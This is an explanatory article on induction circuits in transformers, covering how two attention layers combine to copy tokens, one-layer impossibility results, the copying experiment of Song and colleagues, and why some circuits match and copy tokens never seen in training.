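# When induction circuits learned by gradient descent generalize beyond their training data

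## What is an induction circuit, and what counts as going beyond the training data?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An induction circuit is a small mechanism inside a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley".

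A network may or may not learn this mechanism during gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts its weights to fit the training data. Other mechanisms can fit the same data about as well, such as a table of which token usually follows which, or a rule that copies from one fixed place in the sequence. The mechanisms' predictions diverge on sequences unlike the training data. Researchers call correct prediction on such sequences out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization.

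### How a transformer predicts the next token

The network first turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. Many models add another vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then adds its output to the running vector at each position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers only add to this vector, a later layer can use an earlier layer's output. The network compares the final vector with an output embedding for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

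Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$. A head gives every position $s$ up to $t$ a score,

$$\text{score}(t,s) = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s ,$$

and softmax converts the scores into positive weights $A_{t,s}$ that sum to one. The head then adds $\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$ to the stream at position $t$. So the QK matrix decides where the head attends, and the OV matrix decides what it writes. Engineers usually build each of the two as a product of smaller matrices (query and key, output and value), hence the names. Feed-forward layers, which sit between attention layers in most models, transform each position on its own.

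Training starts from random weights. For each position in a training sequence, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent computes how the loss $L$ changes with each weight and moves all the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times. The updates use only training sequences, so any success on other sequences is a by-product.

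In-context learning means predicting from information that only the input contains, with the weights fixed after training. In-weights learning, or memorization, means predicting from associations that training has stored in the weights.

### The circuit on one short sequence

Take the sequence A B C A, where the right continuation is B. The circuit needs two heads in two different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. Its QK matrix makes each position attend to the one just before it, regardless of which tokens are there. Its OV matrix copies the previous token into the current position, in an altered form that serves as a tag. After this layer, position 2 holds B and a tag for A, position 3 holds C and a tag for B, and position 4 holds A and a tag for C.

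The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 4, its query comes from the current token, A. Its QK matrix compares that query with the tags. The tag for A is at position 2, so the head attends there, and its OV matrix writes the token at that position, which raises the logit of B. If the previous-token head had written A's ordinary embedding as the tag instead of an altered form, the query would match position 1, where A itself is, just as well as position 2.

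Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement by taking apart the weights of small attention-only transformers, then tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used this test to define an induction head. On a repeated random sequence, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching") and raises that token's logit ("copying"). In models with more than one layer, such heads appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from under 0.15 to about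 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still uses nearly the same definition. It adds that in larger models the head is often one part of a wider network of interacting features.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

A single attention layer can also copy, but only crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer attention-only models as collections of "skip-trigrams", rules such as "if *keep* came earlier and the current word is *in*, make *mind* more likely". Each head splits such a rule between its QK and OV matrices, which causes errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Induction requires finding B by the token that came just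 before it, but in the first layer each position holds only its own token and its place in the sequence.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their task, the network must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves the task for sequences of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$, even with an alphabet of three symbols. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols.

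The proof uses a two-player game. Alice holds $k$ bits. Bob holds a number from 1 to $k$ and must name the bit at that position after a single message from Alice. She does not know his number, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. Both players' inputs can be combined into one sequence of length $2k+1$. Bob places a question mark before the bit he needs and a 0 before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, where the correct output is Bob's bit. A one-layer head computes its output as a weighted average over tokens, and Alice's tokens enter the average separately from Bob's. For each head, she can add up her own share and send it as one vector of $m$ numbers plus one normalizing number, which takes about $hmp$ bits over all heads. Bob then adds his share and obtains the network's answer. If the network is always right, the message must carry at least $k$ bits, so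 $hmp$ must grow with $k$.

The bound concerns growth and rules out little at laboratory sizes. A single head with a 128-dimensional embedding easily satisfies it for sequences of 256 tokens. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) used these as its standard settings, yet its one-layer model did badly. The training sequences follow the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger tokens get a new successor in each sequence. A trigger and its successor form an in-context bigram, a pair that holds only within that sequence. On repeated triggers, a two-layer model predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. Bietti and colleagues suspect that a single layer has trouble relating three tokens at once, an explanation that fits the skip-trigram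 errors better than the theorem does.

An induction circuit needs a position that carries information about two neighbouring tokens. In a standard transformer an earlier layer has to supply this information, but a single layer can be enough if the attention heads are changed. Olsson and colleagues made each position's key a trainable mixture of its own key and the previous position's key, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning.

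Two layers can do more than the basic task. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer suffices without feed-forward layers, with the first layer relying on position and the second on similarity between tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two single-head layers with feed-forward layers and normalization can match any fixed number of preceding tokens. When a token has several different successors in the context, that construction returns their frequencies, whereas Sanford and colleagues ask for the latest one. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether gradient descent finds them.

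### Weights as stored pairs

To compare the circuit with its cheaper rivals it helps to see how each of them sits in a weight matrix. Bietti and colleagues treat the matrix as an associative memory, a sum of stored input-output pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

Here $u_i$ is an input embedding, $v_j$ is an output embedding, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength with which the matrix links them. The outer product $v_j u_i^\top$ is itself a matrix. Multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ reads the memory. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular and have length one, then $u_i^\top u_i \approx 1$ and $u_{i'}^\top u_i \approx 0$ for every other input $i'$, so the terms for other inputs nearly vanish and $W u_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Taking the inner product with $v_j$ then recovers the stored strength, $v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions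 are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.09 for $d = 128$. These overlaps are the noise in the memory.

Gradient descent produces matrices of this form. Bietti and colleagues consider one matrix that predicts the next token from the current one, with the embeddings fixed. The gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each pair of current token $z$ and next token $k$. Each coefficient is the model's probability for $k$ after $z$ minus the true probability, weighted by how often $z$ occurs. A step downhill therefore strengthens pairs whose predicted probability is too low and weakens pairs whose predicted probability is too high. A token that never occurs as an input receives no update.

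In a simplified transformer with random, frozen embeddings, the whole induction circuit comes down to three memories:

- The QK matrix of the previous-token head pairs each position $t$ with position $t-1$.
- The QK matrix of the induction head pairs each trigger token with its own tag.
- The OV matrix of the induction head pairs each token with its own output embedding, so that attending to B raises the logit of B.

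None of them pairs A with B. That link stays in the context, and the circuit looks it up afresh each time.

### Two cheaper solutions

A bigram table stores the link between a token and its successor as global bigrams, the next-token probabilities shared by every training sequence. In the simplified transformer, the feed-forward layer can hold this table without any information passing between positions. The table is $\sum_{i,j} \log \pi(j|i)\, w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$, where $\pi(j|i)$ is the probability that $j$ follows $i$, $w_E$ is a token's input embedding and $w_U$ is its output embedding.

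A positional shortcut uses the context but finds the answer by its position, for example by copying the token two positions back. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) contrasts this shortcut with the induction head and links which one a model learns to how much the distance to the trigger varies in the training data.

Suppose that B is the usual successor of A in the training data, and that most training sequences look like A B C A.

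| Solution | What the weights hold | Prediction after A B C A | Prediction after D A C E F A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | "find the earlier copy, take its successor" | B | C |
| Bigram table | "B follows A" | B | B |
| Positional shortcut | "take the token two places back" | B | E |

All three solutions make the same prediction on the shorter sequence, so training on sequences like it gives the circuit no advantage in loss. Gradient descent also tends to learn simpler solutions first. On the longer sequence, the three predictions differ. C is correct there if A is a trigger token whose successor changes from one sequence to the next. If B follows A in every sequence, the table's prediction is correct instead of the circuit's.

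### Four kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" can mean at least four different things, and a success on one is weak evidence about the others.

A shift to **new statistics over known tokens** keeps the vocabulary the same but changes the tokens' frequencies or pairings. The random-token test of Elhage and colleagues is one example, since it drew its tokens from the model's ordinary vocabulary. Another is part of a test in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024), which trained on 64 tokens of very unequal frequency and tested on the same 64 at equal frequency. This kind of shift makes a bigram table useless but leaves all three of the circuit's memories intact.

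In the new-token case, a token appears in a role it never had in training. A circuit with the right wiring can still fail here, because the induction head's QK matrix may hold pairs only for the tokens that served as triggers in training. Bietti and colleagues found that after training with fixed triggers, the induction head was active only for those triggers, while after training with varying triggers, it was active for every repeated token.

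Going beyond the training data can also mean handling new positions or lengths. The previous-token head in the simplified transformer stores a pair linking each position to the one before it, but only up to the length of the longest training sequence. Position encodings based on the distance between tokens don't need these stored pairs, because "one step back" is the same relation at every position. Several things can change in such a test. The whole context can get longer, the gap between two occurrences can change (which defeats the positional shortcut), or the repeated passage can grow. Song and colleagues tested repeated passages of 25 tokens after training on passages of 10–19. They also changed the token frequencies in that test, so a failure would not by itself show which change caused it.

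A task can go beyond the training data by combining familiar steps into an unfamiliar chain. Sanford and colleagues mention a "2-hop" version of their task, in which the second lookup starts from the result of the first. The model goes from A to its successor B, then from an earlier B to that B's successor. A network can perform single lookups without error but have no component that passes the result of one to the next. Song and colleagues also use "composition" to mean the way two layers join to form a single induction circuit. A model can have this kind of composition and still fail on a chain of two lookups.

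Even a circuit that still works under all four shifts predicts correctly only when the earlier part of a sequence indicates what comes next. Olsson and colleagues tracked individual predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". As the induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs".

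## What changes inside a small transformer when it starts to copy correctly on new data?

Song and colleagues took measurements inside a very small transformer while it learned to copy, because a falling loss doesn't show whether a model has learned an induction circuit or a simpler mechanism. At about step 2,000, the model's errors on unfamiliar sequences dropped sharply. At the same time, the second layer's QK matrix aligned with the first layer's OV matrix.

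### The copying task

Every training sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. To build one, Song and colleagues pick a segment length $L$ between 10 and 19 and draw the segment's tokens independently from a power law, which makes a few tokens very common and most rare. They place two copies of the segment in the sequence and fill the remaining $64-2L$ places with tokens drawn from the same power law. The filler can come before, between and after the copies. A token and its copy can be anywhere from 10 to 53 places apart, so copying from a fixed distance doesn't solve the task.

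Unlike in training, all 64 tokens are equally likely in the unfamiliar test sequences, and the repeated segment has 25 tokens. Knowing which tokens are common therefore doesn't help, and a model that had learned to stop copying after 19 tokens would fail on the rest of the segment. The test is otherwise mild, because the sequences still fit within 64 positions and the two copies start 25 to 38 positions apart, distances that also occur in training.

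The model has two attention layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. It uses rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Each training step uses 50 newly generated sequences, so memorizing whole sequences doesn't help.

Song and colleagues count how often the model's top prediction is wrong within the second copy, leaving out the first few tokens. No model could predict the first token of the repeat, because there is no sign that a repeat is about to begin. The next few are also hard to predict, because a common token may have occurred at several earlier places. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) makes the same point about copying in general, that when tokens recur, matching by content may not identify which occurrence to copy from.

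### Two phases of learning

In the first phase, which Song and colleagues call weak learning, the model predicts the most common token whatever the sequence contains. This slightly lowers the error on familiar sequences but not on the uniform test sequences, where a fixed guess is right 1 time in 64. In the second phase, the model learns the copying rule, and both errors fall.

A one-layer model with the same settings was still in the first phase after 20,000 steps. Song and colleagues found that the probabilities it gave to the actual next tokens almost exactly matched the power law, on both the uniform and the familiar sequences, so the model was reproducing the training frequencies and ignoring the context. Larger models went through the same sharp transition as the two-layer one: two layers with feed-forward parts, four layers of four heads, and eight layers of eight heads.

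After training, the two-layer model made fewer errors on the unfamiliar sequences than on the familiar ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to the longer segment, which gives the model more evidence of a repeat. The even token frequencies probably help too, since tokens drawn uniformly repeat by accident less often than tokens drawn from a power law, and each accidental repeat is a possible false match.

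### Measuring the link between the layers

The induction head can find the right place only if its QK matrix responds to what the previous-token head has written. The matrix that describes this link is the product of the second layer's QK matrix and the first layer's OV matrix,

$$M = W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} .$$

The **diagonal score** compares the entries on the diagonal of $M$ with all its entries:

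$$z = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_i(M_{ii}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}(M_{ij})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}(M_{ij})} .$$

For a random matrix, $z$ is close to zero. It reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{d-1}$, or about 7.9 for $d = 64$, when the matrix is a positive multiple of the identity, with equal positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The **subspace matching score** asks whether the first layer writes into the directions that the second layer reads. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions a matrix responds to, and the directions it writes into, by strength. Song and colleagues take the ten strongest reading directions of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the ten strongest writing directions of $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ as the columns of $V$. The score is

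$$\sigma_{\max}(U^\top V) = \max_{\|a\|=\|b\|=1} \langle Ua, Vb\rangle ,$$

the cosine of the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. This is a lenient measure. One shared direction is enough for a perfect score of 1, and two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space already score roughly 0.7. Song and colleagues also computed an average over all ten directions, for which the chance level is much lower, and repeated the measurement with 5, 15 and 20 directions. The results were qualitatively the same.

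Two further scores describe where the heads attend. Let $A_{t,s}$ be the attention from position $t$ to position $s$ in a sequence of length $T$. Then

$$\text{previous-token score} = \operatorname{mean}\Big(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{t,t-1}\Big), \qquad \text{induction score} = \operatorname{mean}\Big(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I} A_{t,\,t-\Delta+1}\Big),$$

where both means run over test sequences, $I$ is the set of positions in the second copy, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the copies. Position $t-\Delta$ holds the earlier occurrence of the current token, so $t-\Delta+1$ holds the token to copy. Song and colleagues measure the previous-token score on uniformly random tokens, where the head can rely only on position. A head that spread its attention evenly over 64 tokens would score about 0.06. They measure the induction score on the unfamiliar test sequences.

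The last measure, the **token matching ratio**, leaves position out altogether. With $e_j$ for the embedding of token $j$, it is the share of tokens for which

$$\arg\max_{j' \le j}\; e_j^\top M e_{j'} = j ,$$

that is, the share that match themselves better than they match any other token in the comparison. (As printed, the formula compares each token only with those listed before it in the vocabulary.)

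Before the transition, the two subspaces were about as unrelated as at random initialization. Around step 2,000 a large diagonal appeared in $M$ and the subspaces aligned, just as the errors fell. By the end of training the first head attended mostly to the previous position, even among random tokens, and the second layer matched tokens by identity. With rotary encoding, the QK matrix between two tokens depends on their distance. Song and colleagues first used the matrix for distance zero, then repeated the measurements for distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and found no important difference.

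### Why a product near the identity finds equal tokens

Suppose the first head attends only to the previous position. Position $s$ then holds its own token's vector $x_s$ plus the tag $W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{s-1}$. When the second head compares the current token $x_t$ with position $s$, the tag contributes

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{s-1} = x_t^\top M x_{s-1} .$$

If $M = \lambda I + \text{noise}$ with $\lambda > 0$, the attention score is roughly $\lambda\, x_t^\top x_{s-1}$. Among vectors of the same length, the inner product is largest when $x_{s-1}$ equals $x_t$, so the head attends to the position just after an earlier copy of the current token. In the sequence A B C A, the last A gets a score of about $\lambda$ at position 2, where the tag is A, and near zero at position 3, where the tag is B.

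The noise matters only relative to $\lambda$. If the noise entries have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the embeddings have length one, the noise shifts each score by about $\sigma$, so the true match stands out when $\lambda$ is several times $\sigma$. When $z$ is well below its maximum, it is close to $\lambda/\sigma$, so Song and colleagues interpret $z$ as a signal-to-noise ratio.

This calculation doesn't depend on how common a token is or how long the segment has lasted. The circuit makes the same comparison for the 25th token as for the 10th, so neither change in the test data interferes with it.

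The match can use only part of the embedding. Song and colleagues describe an idealized version in which the first layer's OV matrix is $VU^\top$ plus noise and the second layer's QK matrix is $UV^\top$ plus noise, where $U$ and $V$ now each have $r$ perpendicular unit-length columns. The product is about $UU^\top$, which projects each embedding onto $r$ dimensions and compares the projections. This matrix still has a larger-than-average diagonal, but even without noise its diagonal score is only about $\sqrt{r}$, or 3.2 for ten dimensions. A moderate score can therefore come from a noisy match over the whole embedding or a clean match over a small part of it. Song and colleagues later looked for such a shared subspace in large language models.

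The identity matrix contains no list of tokens, so a circuit built on it might seem bound to work for any token whatever. The experiment doesn't test this, because training and test sequences use the same 64 tokens. Nor can the diagonal score settle it. If the 64 embeddings were perpendicular vectors of length one in the 64-dimensional space, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} e_j e_j^\top = I ,$$

and a memory that stores a separate pair for each known token would be the same matrix as a general test for equality. Only tokens absent from training could tell the two apart. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, warn of the same problem in other synthetic tasks: when the tokens to be matched come from a fixed, finite set, a model can memorize the set and run the circuit only for its members.

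### Does the circuit cause the drop in error?

In the small copying model, errors and internal structure changed together. Song and colleagues did not block the alignment in that model to see whether copying would fail, and the timing alone does not show which change caused the other. Two later experiments on related tasks make a causal link more plausible.

Gonon and colleagues replaced tokens with random Gaussian vectors. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model must output the vector that followed that earlier one, up to a fixed linear map and some noise. The vectors are new in every sequence, so there is no token table to memorize. Previous-token and induction scores stayed near chance during a long plateau in the loss, then rose to nearly 1 exactly as the loss dropped. They varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the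 context up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings delayed or prevented the transition, but both scores were high in every model that solved the task.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to an intervention. It reduces a small model to 19 effective parameters, three of which grow large in training and together form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another uses that item to match the query to the right label, and the third outputs the label. The head still emerged, slightly faster, without the other 16 parameters. In that model at least, the circuit doesn't need another mechanism to help it form.

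Song and colleagues say they cannot explain why the change is so sudden. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derive an explanation for the first half of the circuit. They train a single attention layer to output, at each position, the token one place back, and describe its attention matrix as a sum of two patterns, $A = aE + bP$. The matrix $E$ spreads attention evenly over the whole sequence, $P$ attends only to the previous position, and $a$ and $b$ give the strength of each pattern. They then calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior distribution over the weights. With softmax attention there are two competing optima, one with weak and one with strong previous-token attention. More training data favours the strong one, and at about 300 training sequences in their example it becomes the more probable of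 the two, so the best solution jumps from weak to strong previous-token attention. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, the previous-token pattern sharpens gradually instead. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer reproduced both results.

This supports the idea that softmax contributes to the abruptness, but the theory doesn't directly apply to step 2,000 of the copying experiment. The theory describes a jump as the amount of data grows, and Lavie and colleagues treat separately the question of whether an optimizer reaches the best solution. Their layer is also trained with the previous token as its target, whereas the first head in the two-layer model gets a useful signal only through the second.

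### What happens when only a few patterns repeat

Song and colleagues also varied the diversity of the repeated segments by taking them all from a fixed pool of $S$ patterns, while the filler and the placement stayed random. As the pool shrank from 1,000 patterns to 750, the model needed more steps to generalize. Below about 740 patterns, it failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, though it could still reach a low error on familiar sequences by memorizing the patterns, especially when the pool was small.

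Training for 20,000 steps at 50 sequences per step uses a million sequences. Each pattern appears in about 10,000 of them if the pool has 100 patterns, and in about 1,000 if it has 1,000. A model that has stored a pattern in its weights can predict the rest of it from the opening tokens. Unlike copying, this also works on the first occurrence of the segment, where an induction circuit has nothing to look up.

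The two kinds of model also differed internally. With 1,000 training patterns, all the measures developed much as they had with unlimited patterns, but with 100 they did not. Song and colleagues compared attention on an unfamiliar sequence at step 16,000. In the model trained on 1,000 patterns, the first head attended to the previous position and the second to the tokens to be copied. In the model trained on 100, both heads followed diagonal bands unrelated to where the segment repeated.

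*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found a similar trade-off. Models that overfitted repeated training data lost a disproportionate share of their copying ability, and their induction heads weakened. In one two-layer model, a skip-trigram head seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely.

The figure of 740 comes from one small model, one task and one training budget. Zhong's talk on the experiment, *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?* (2025), describes critical thresholds in both diversity and training steps, and the two are hard to separate here. Smaller pools slow learning, so a model with 700 patterns might need more than 20,000 steps. Or memorization might leave too little error to drive the circuit's formation at all, so more steps wouldn't help. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also reports a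 critical diversity in a task with Markov chains, and its evidence there points to the speed of learning. Zhong (2026) still lists the role of pattern diversity as an open problem in *Out-of-distribution generalization, induction heads*.

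## Why do some induction circuits work on tokens never seen in training?

The copying experiment of Song and colleagues leaves open whether their model compares tokens in general or only recognizes the 64 tokens in its training data. The answer depends on the form of the matching matrix $M$, the product of the second layer's QK matrix and the first layer's OV matrix. It can be a table,

$$M = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k e_k^\top ,$$

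where $Q$ is the set of tokens that the head has learned to match and $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. The simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues, which stores one pair for each trigger token, leads to this form. Or it can be a positive multiple of the identity matrix, $M = \lambda I$, which matches a token with itself whether or not it ever occurred in training.

### A long table works like a general rule

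The two forms can be hard to tell apart even on unseen tokens. As an illustration, suppose that all embeddings are independent random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions, and that the table holds $V$ tokens with equal weight. A token's score against itself is

$$e_j^\top M e_j = \sum_{k \in Q} (e_k^\top e_j)^2 .$$

The squared overlap of two different random vectors is $1/d$ on average. A token in the table receives 1 from its own entry and about $1/d$ from each of the other $V-1$ entries, for a total of about $1 + (V-1)/d$. An unseen token has no entry but still receives about $1/d$ from each of the $V$ entries, for a total of about $V/d$.

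| Dimension $d$ | Tokens in the table $V$ | Trained token against itself | Unseen token against itself | Typical false match, unseen against trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 16.6 | 15.6 | 2.1 |

Softmax depends on the differences between scores. Suppose training scales $M$ until a trained token scores 10 against itself. In the first row, an unseen token would then score 0.6 against itself, so its match would get only 1.8 times the attention of a position with score zero. In the second row, it would score 9.4, and its match would get about 12,000 times the attention of a position with score zero.

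A model with a large training vocabulary and a small embedding should match unseen tokens almost as well as familiar ones. For example, 1,000 random vectors in 64 dimensions cover all directions about evenly, so their outer products add up to roughly $(V/d)\,I$. If the vocabulary is small and the embedding is large, as with 64 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the vectors span a small part of the space and $M$ discards the rest. False matches are then half the size of the true one, and in a context with dozens of different tokens, one of them will probably exceed it.

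Real training departs from these assumptions because it gives frequent tokens more weight than rare ones and changes the embeddings, including those of tokens that never occur in the training data.

### Which training data lead to which form

With two fixed triggers, Bietti and colleagues' induction head responded mainly to those two tokens, as a lookup table would. In 128 dimensions, a table with two entries gives any other token a score of about 0.016 against itself.

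After training with varying triggers, the head responded to every repeated token, but this doesn't require a general rule either. The triggers came from the same 65 characters used in the test, so a table with 65 entries would be enough. Varying the triggers also slowed the learning of the circuit, and Bietti and colleagues suspect this was because the QK matrix had more pairs to store. If they are right, their model was filling in a table, since the identity form has no separate pairs to store.

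Memorizing a table of tokens doesn't help when every sequence uses new ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes training on items and labels whose vectors are random and new in every sequence. If any rotation or reflection $F$ leaves the distribution of the vectors unchanged, it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. The part of the gradient that governs the matching of items, $G$, therefore satisfies $G = F G F^\top$ for every $F$, which is true only of multiples of the identity. Training that starts from zero weights and follows the average gradient keeps the matching matrix in the form $\lambda I$. Ordinary training on random batches ended with the same structure. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to fixed vocabularies by relabelling tokens instead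 of rotating vectors.

### How varied the tokens must be

Most training data lie between these extremes, with tokens that recur in different roles. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with short programs such as "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", where the model must give the printed value. Each training example replaces α and β with variable names, and the test uses names that never appeared in training.

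They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any set of such templates, provided that no input fits two of them. With probability at least $1 - \delta - e^{-cn}$, the error on unseen names is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The data diversity $\rho$ depends on the most overused name: it is one divided by the highest probability, over all templates and names, that a name fills one of the template's placeholders. If every example draws two names at random from a list of $V$, each name appears with probability $2/V$, so $\rho = V/2$. More examples with the same few names reduce only the first term.

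The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network in which only the output layer learns, so we can learn little from it about how an induction circuit forms. But it does show that attention, by comparing tokens with one another, gives the network information about which positions hold the same token, and renaming the variables doesn't change that information. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that fully connected networks, which lack this comparison, fail on unseen names no matter how much data they are trained on.

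Based on their proof, they added $aI$ to each head's QK matrix, where $a$ is a single trainable number. This in effect builds in the identity form. On several tasks, transformers with this change needed about a tenth of the data. In another experiment, smaller embeddings generally did better on unseen symbols, as expected from the ratio $V/d$, although changing the embedding dimension also changes much else in a network.

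Ordinary training can produce something similar on its own. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) found QK matrices close to the identity in pretrained transformers, particularly those for images. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found strong diagonals in some heads of the language model GPT-2. Both findings concern weights within one layer, whereas the matching matrix of an induction circuit connects two layers.

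### The rest of the circuit

A good match achieves nothing if the previous-token head has not written a tag. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, analyze a transformer that adds to each earlier token's key a vector for its distance, $r_{-1}$ for one step back. The previous-token head's QK matrix then becomes a table too,

$$W_{QK}^{(1)} = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k\, r_{-1}^\top ,$$

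with an entry that links each known token to "one step back". Wang and Sato remark that the circuit doesn't activate on unfamiliar tokens, because the current token has no entry to send the head's attention back. A transformer with absolute positions avoids this problem by linking positions to positions, regardless of the tokens.

A large vocabulary helps with matching, but it doesn't help here. The score of an unseen token $u$ is $\sum_k e_k^\top e_u$, and these overlaps are negative as often as positive because they aren't squared. A component shared by all embeddings would solve the problem, because the head could respond to it instead of to individual tokens.

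The circuit must also be able to output the token it finds. Boix-Adserà and colleagues isolated this step with a task in which the input is one token and the answer is the same token. With only one token to attend to, the output depends on the OV matrix. Early updates to this matrix are combinations of $e_k e_k^\top$ for the trained tokens. They again act as a lookup table, and their effect on an unseen token shrinks as the embedding dimension grows. The paper proves that in the limit of large dimension, the loss on unseen tokens doesn't fall at the start of training, even while the training loss does. Copying also failed in experiments as the dimension grew. Adding $bI$ to the OV matrix, with one trainable number $b$ per head, fixed this.

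A trained head can fail to copy many tokens reliably, even ones that appeared in training. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines language models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. On a random sample of 26 tokens, one representative induction head tended to raise the logit of whichever token it attended to. Over the full vocabulary, however, the copied token got the highest logit for only about one token in five. Other heads may copy some of the remaining tokens.

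More varied data help with this step as well. When Bietti and colleagues drew the triggers' successors from ordinary letter-pair frequencies, accuracy fell on unusual successors. Training with uniformly random successors gave good accuracy on both common and unusual ones.

### Why unseen tokens become hard to tell apart

All of this assumes that each unseen token keeps a distinct embedding. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show that training can make these embeddings nearly identical. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so each step pushes down the scores of the absent tokens and moves their output vectors in much the same direction. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, meanwhile erodes their initial differences. For two absent tokens with output vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$, Lazić and colleagues prove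 that after one step of gradient descent

$$\|W_i' - W_j'\| \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\, \|W_i - W_j\| ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is now the strength of the weight decay, $r$ bounds the length of the network's final vector, and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. The vectors draw together whenever $r^2 p < \lambda$, which happens once the model has learned that these tokens don't occur. With AdamW, a more common optimizer that the proof doesn't cover, the same thing happened in experiments.

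Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so the collapse affects matching too. If two unseen tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even a perfect identity matrix gives a false match between them 90% of the score of a true match.

Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer models on logic puzzles of the form "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with up to 20 symbols per puzzle and written-out reasoning. The training symbols came from a set of 150 to 9,600 tokens, and another 100 tokens never appeared in training. The standard model failed if even one symbol in a puzzle was unseen. It had learned never to output such a token, so its reasoning left the symbol out or replaced it with a familiar one.

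An extra head that adds the attended tokens' embeddings directly to the output, related to the $bI$ correction, helped when only one symbol was unseen. Early in training, models with 600 or more symbols copied the unseen symbol correctly, but only the model with 9,600 continued to do so. When all the symbols were unseen, the extra head failed at every level of diversity, as expected if the model can't tell them apart.

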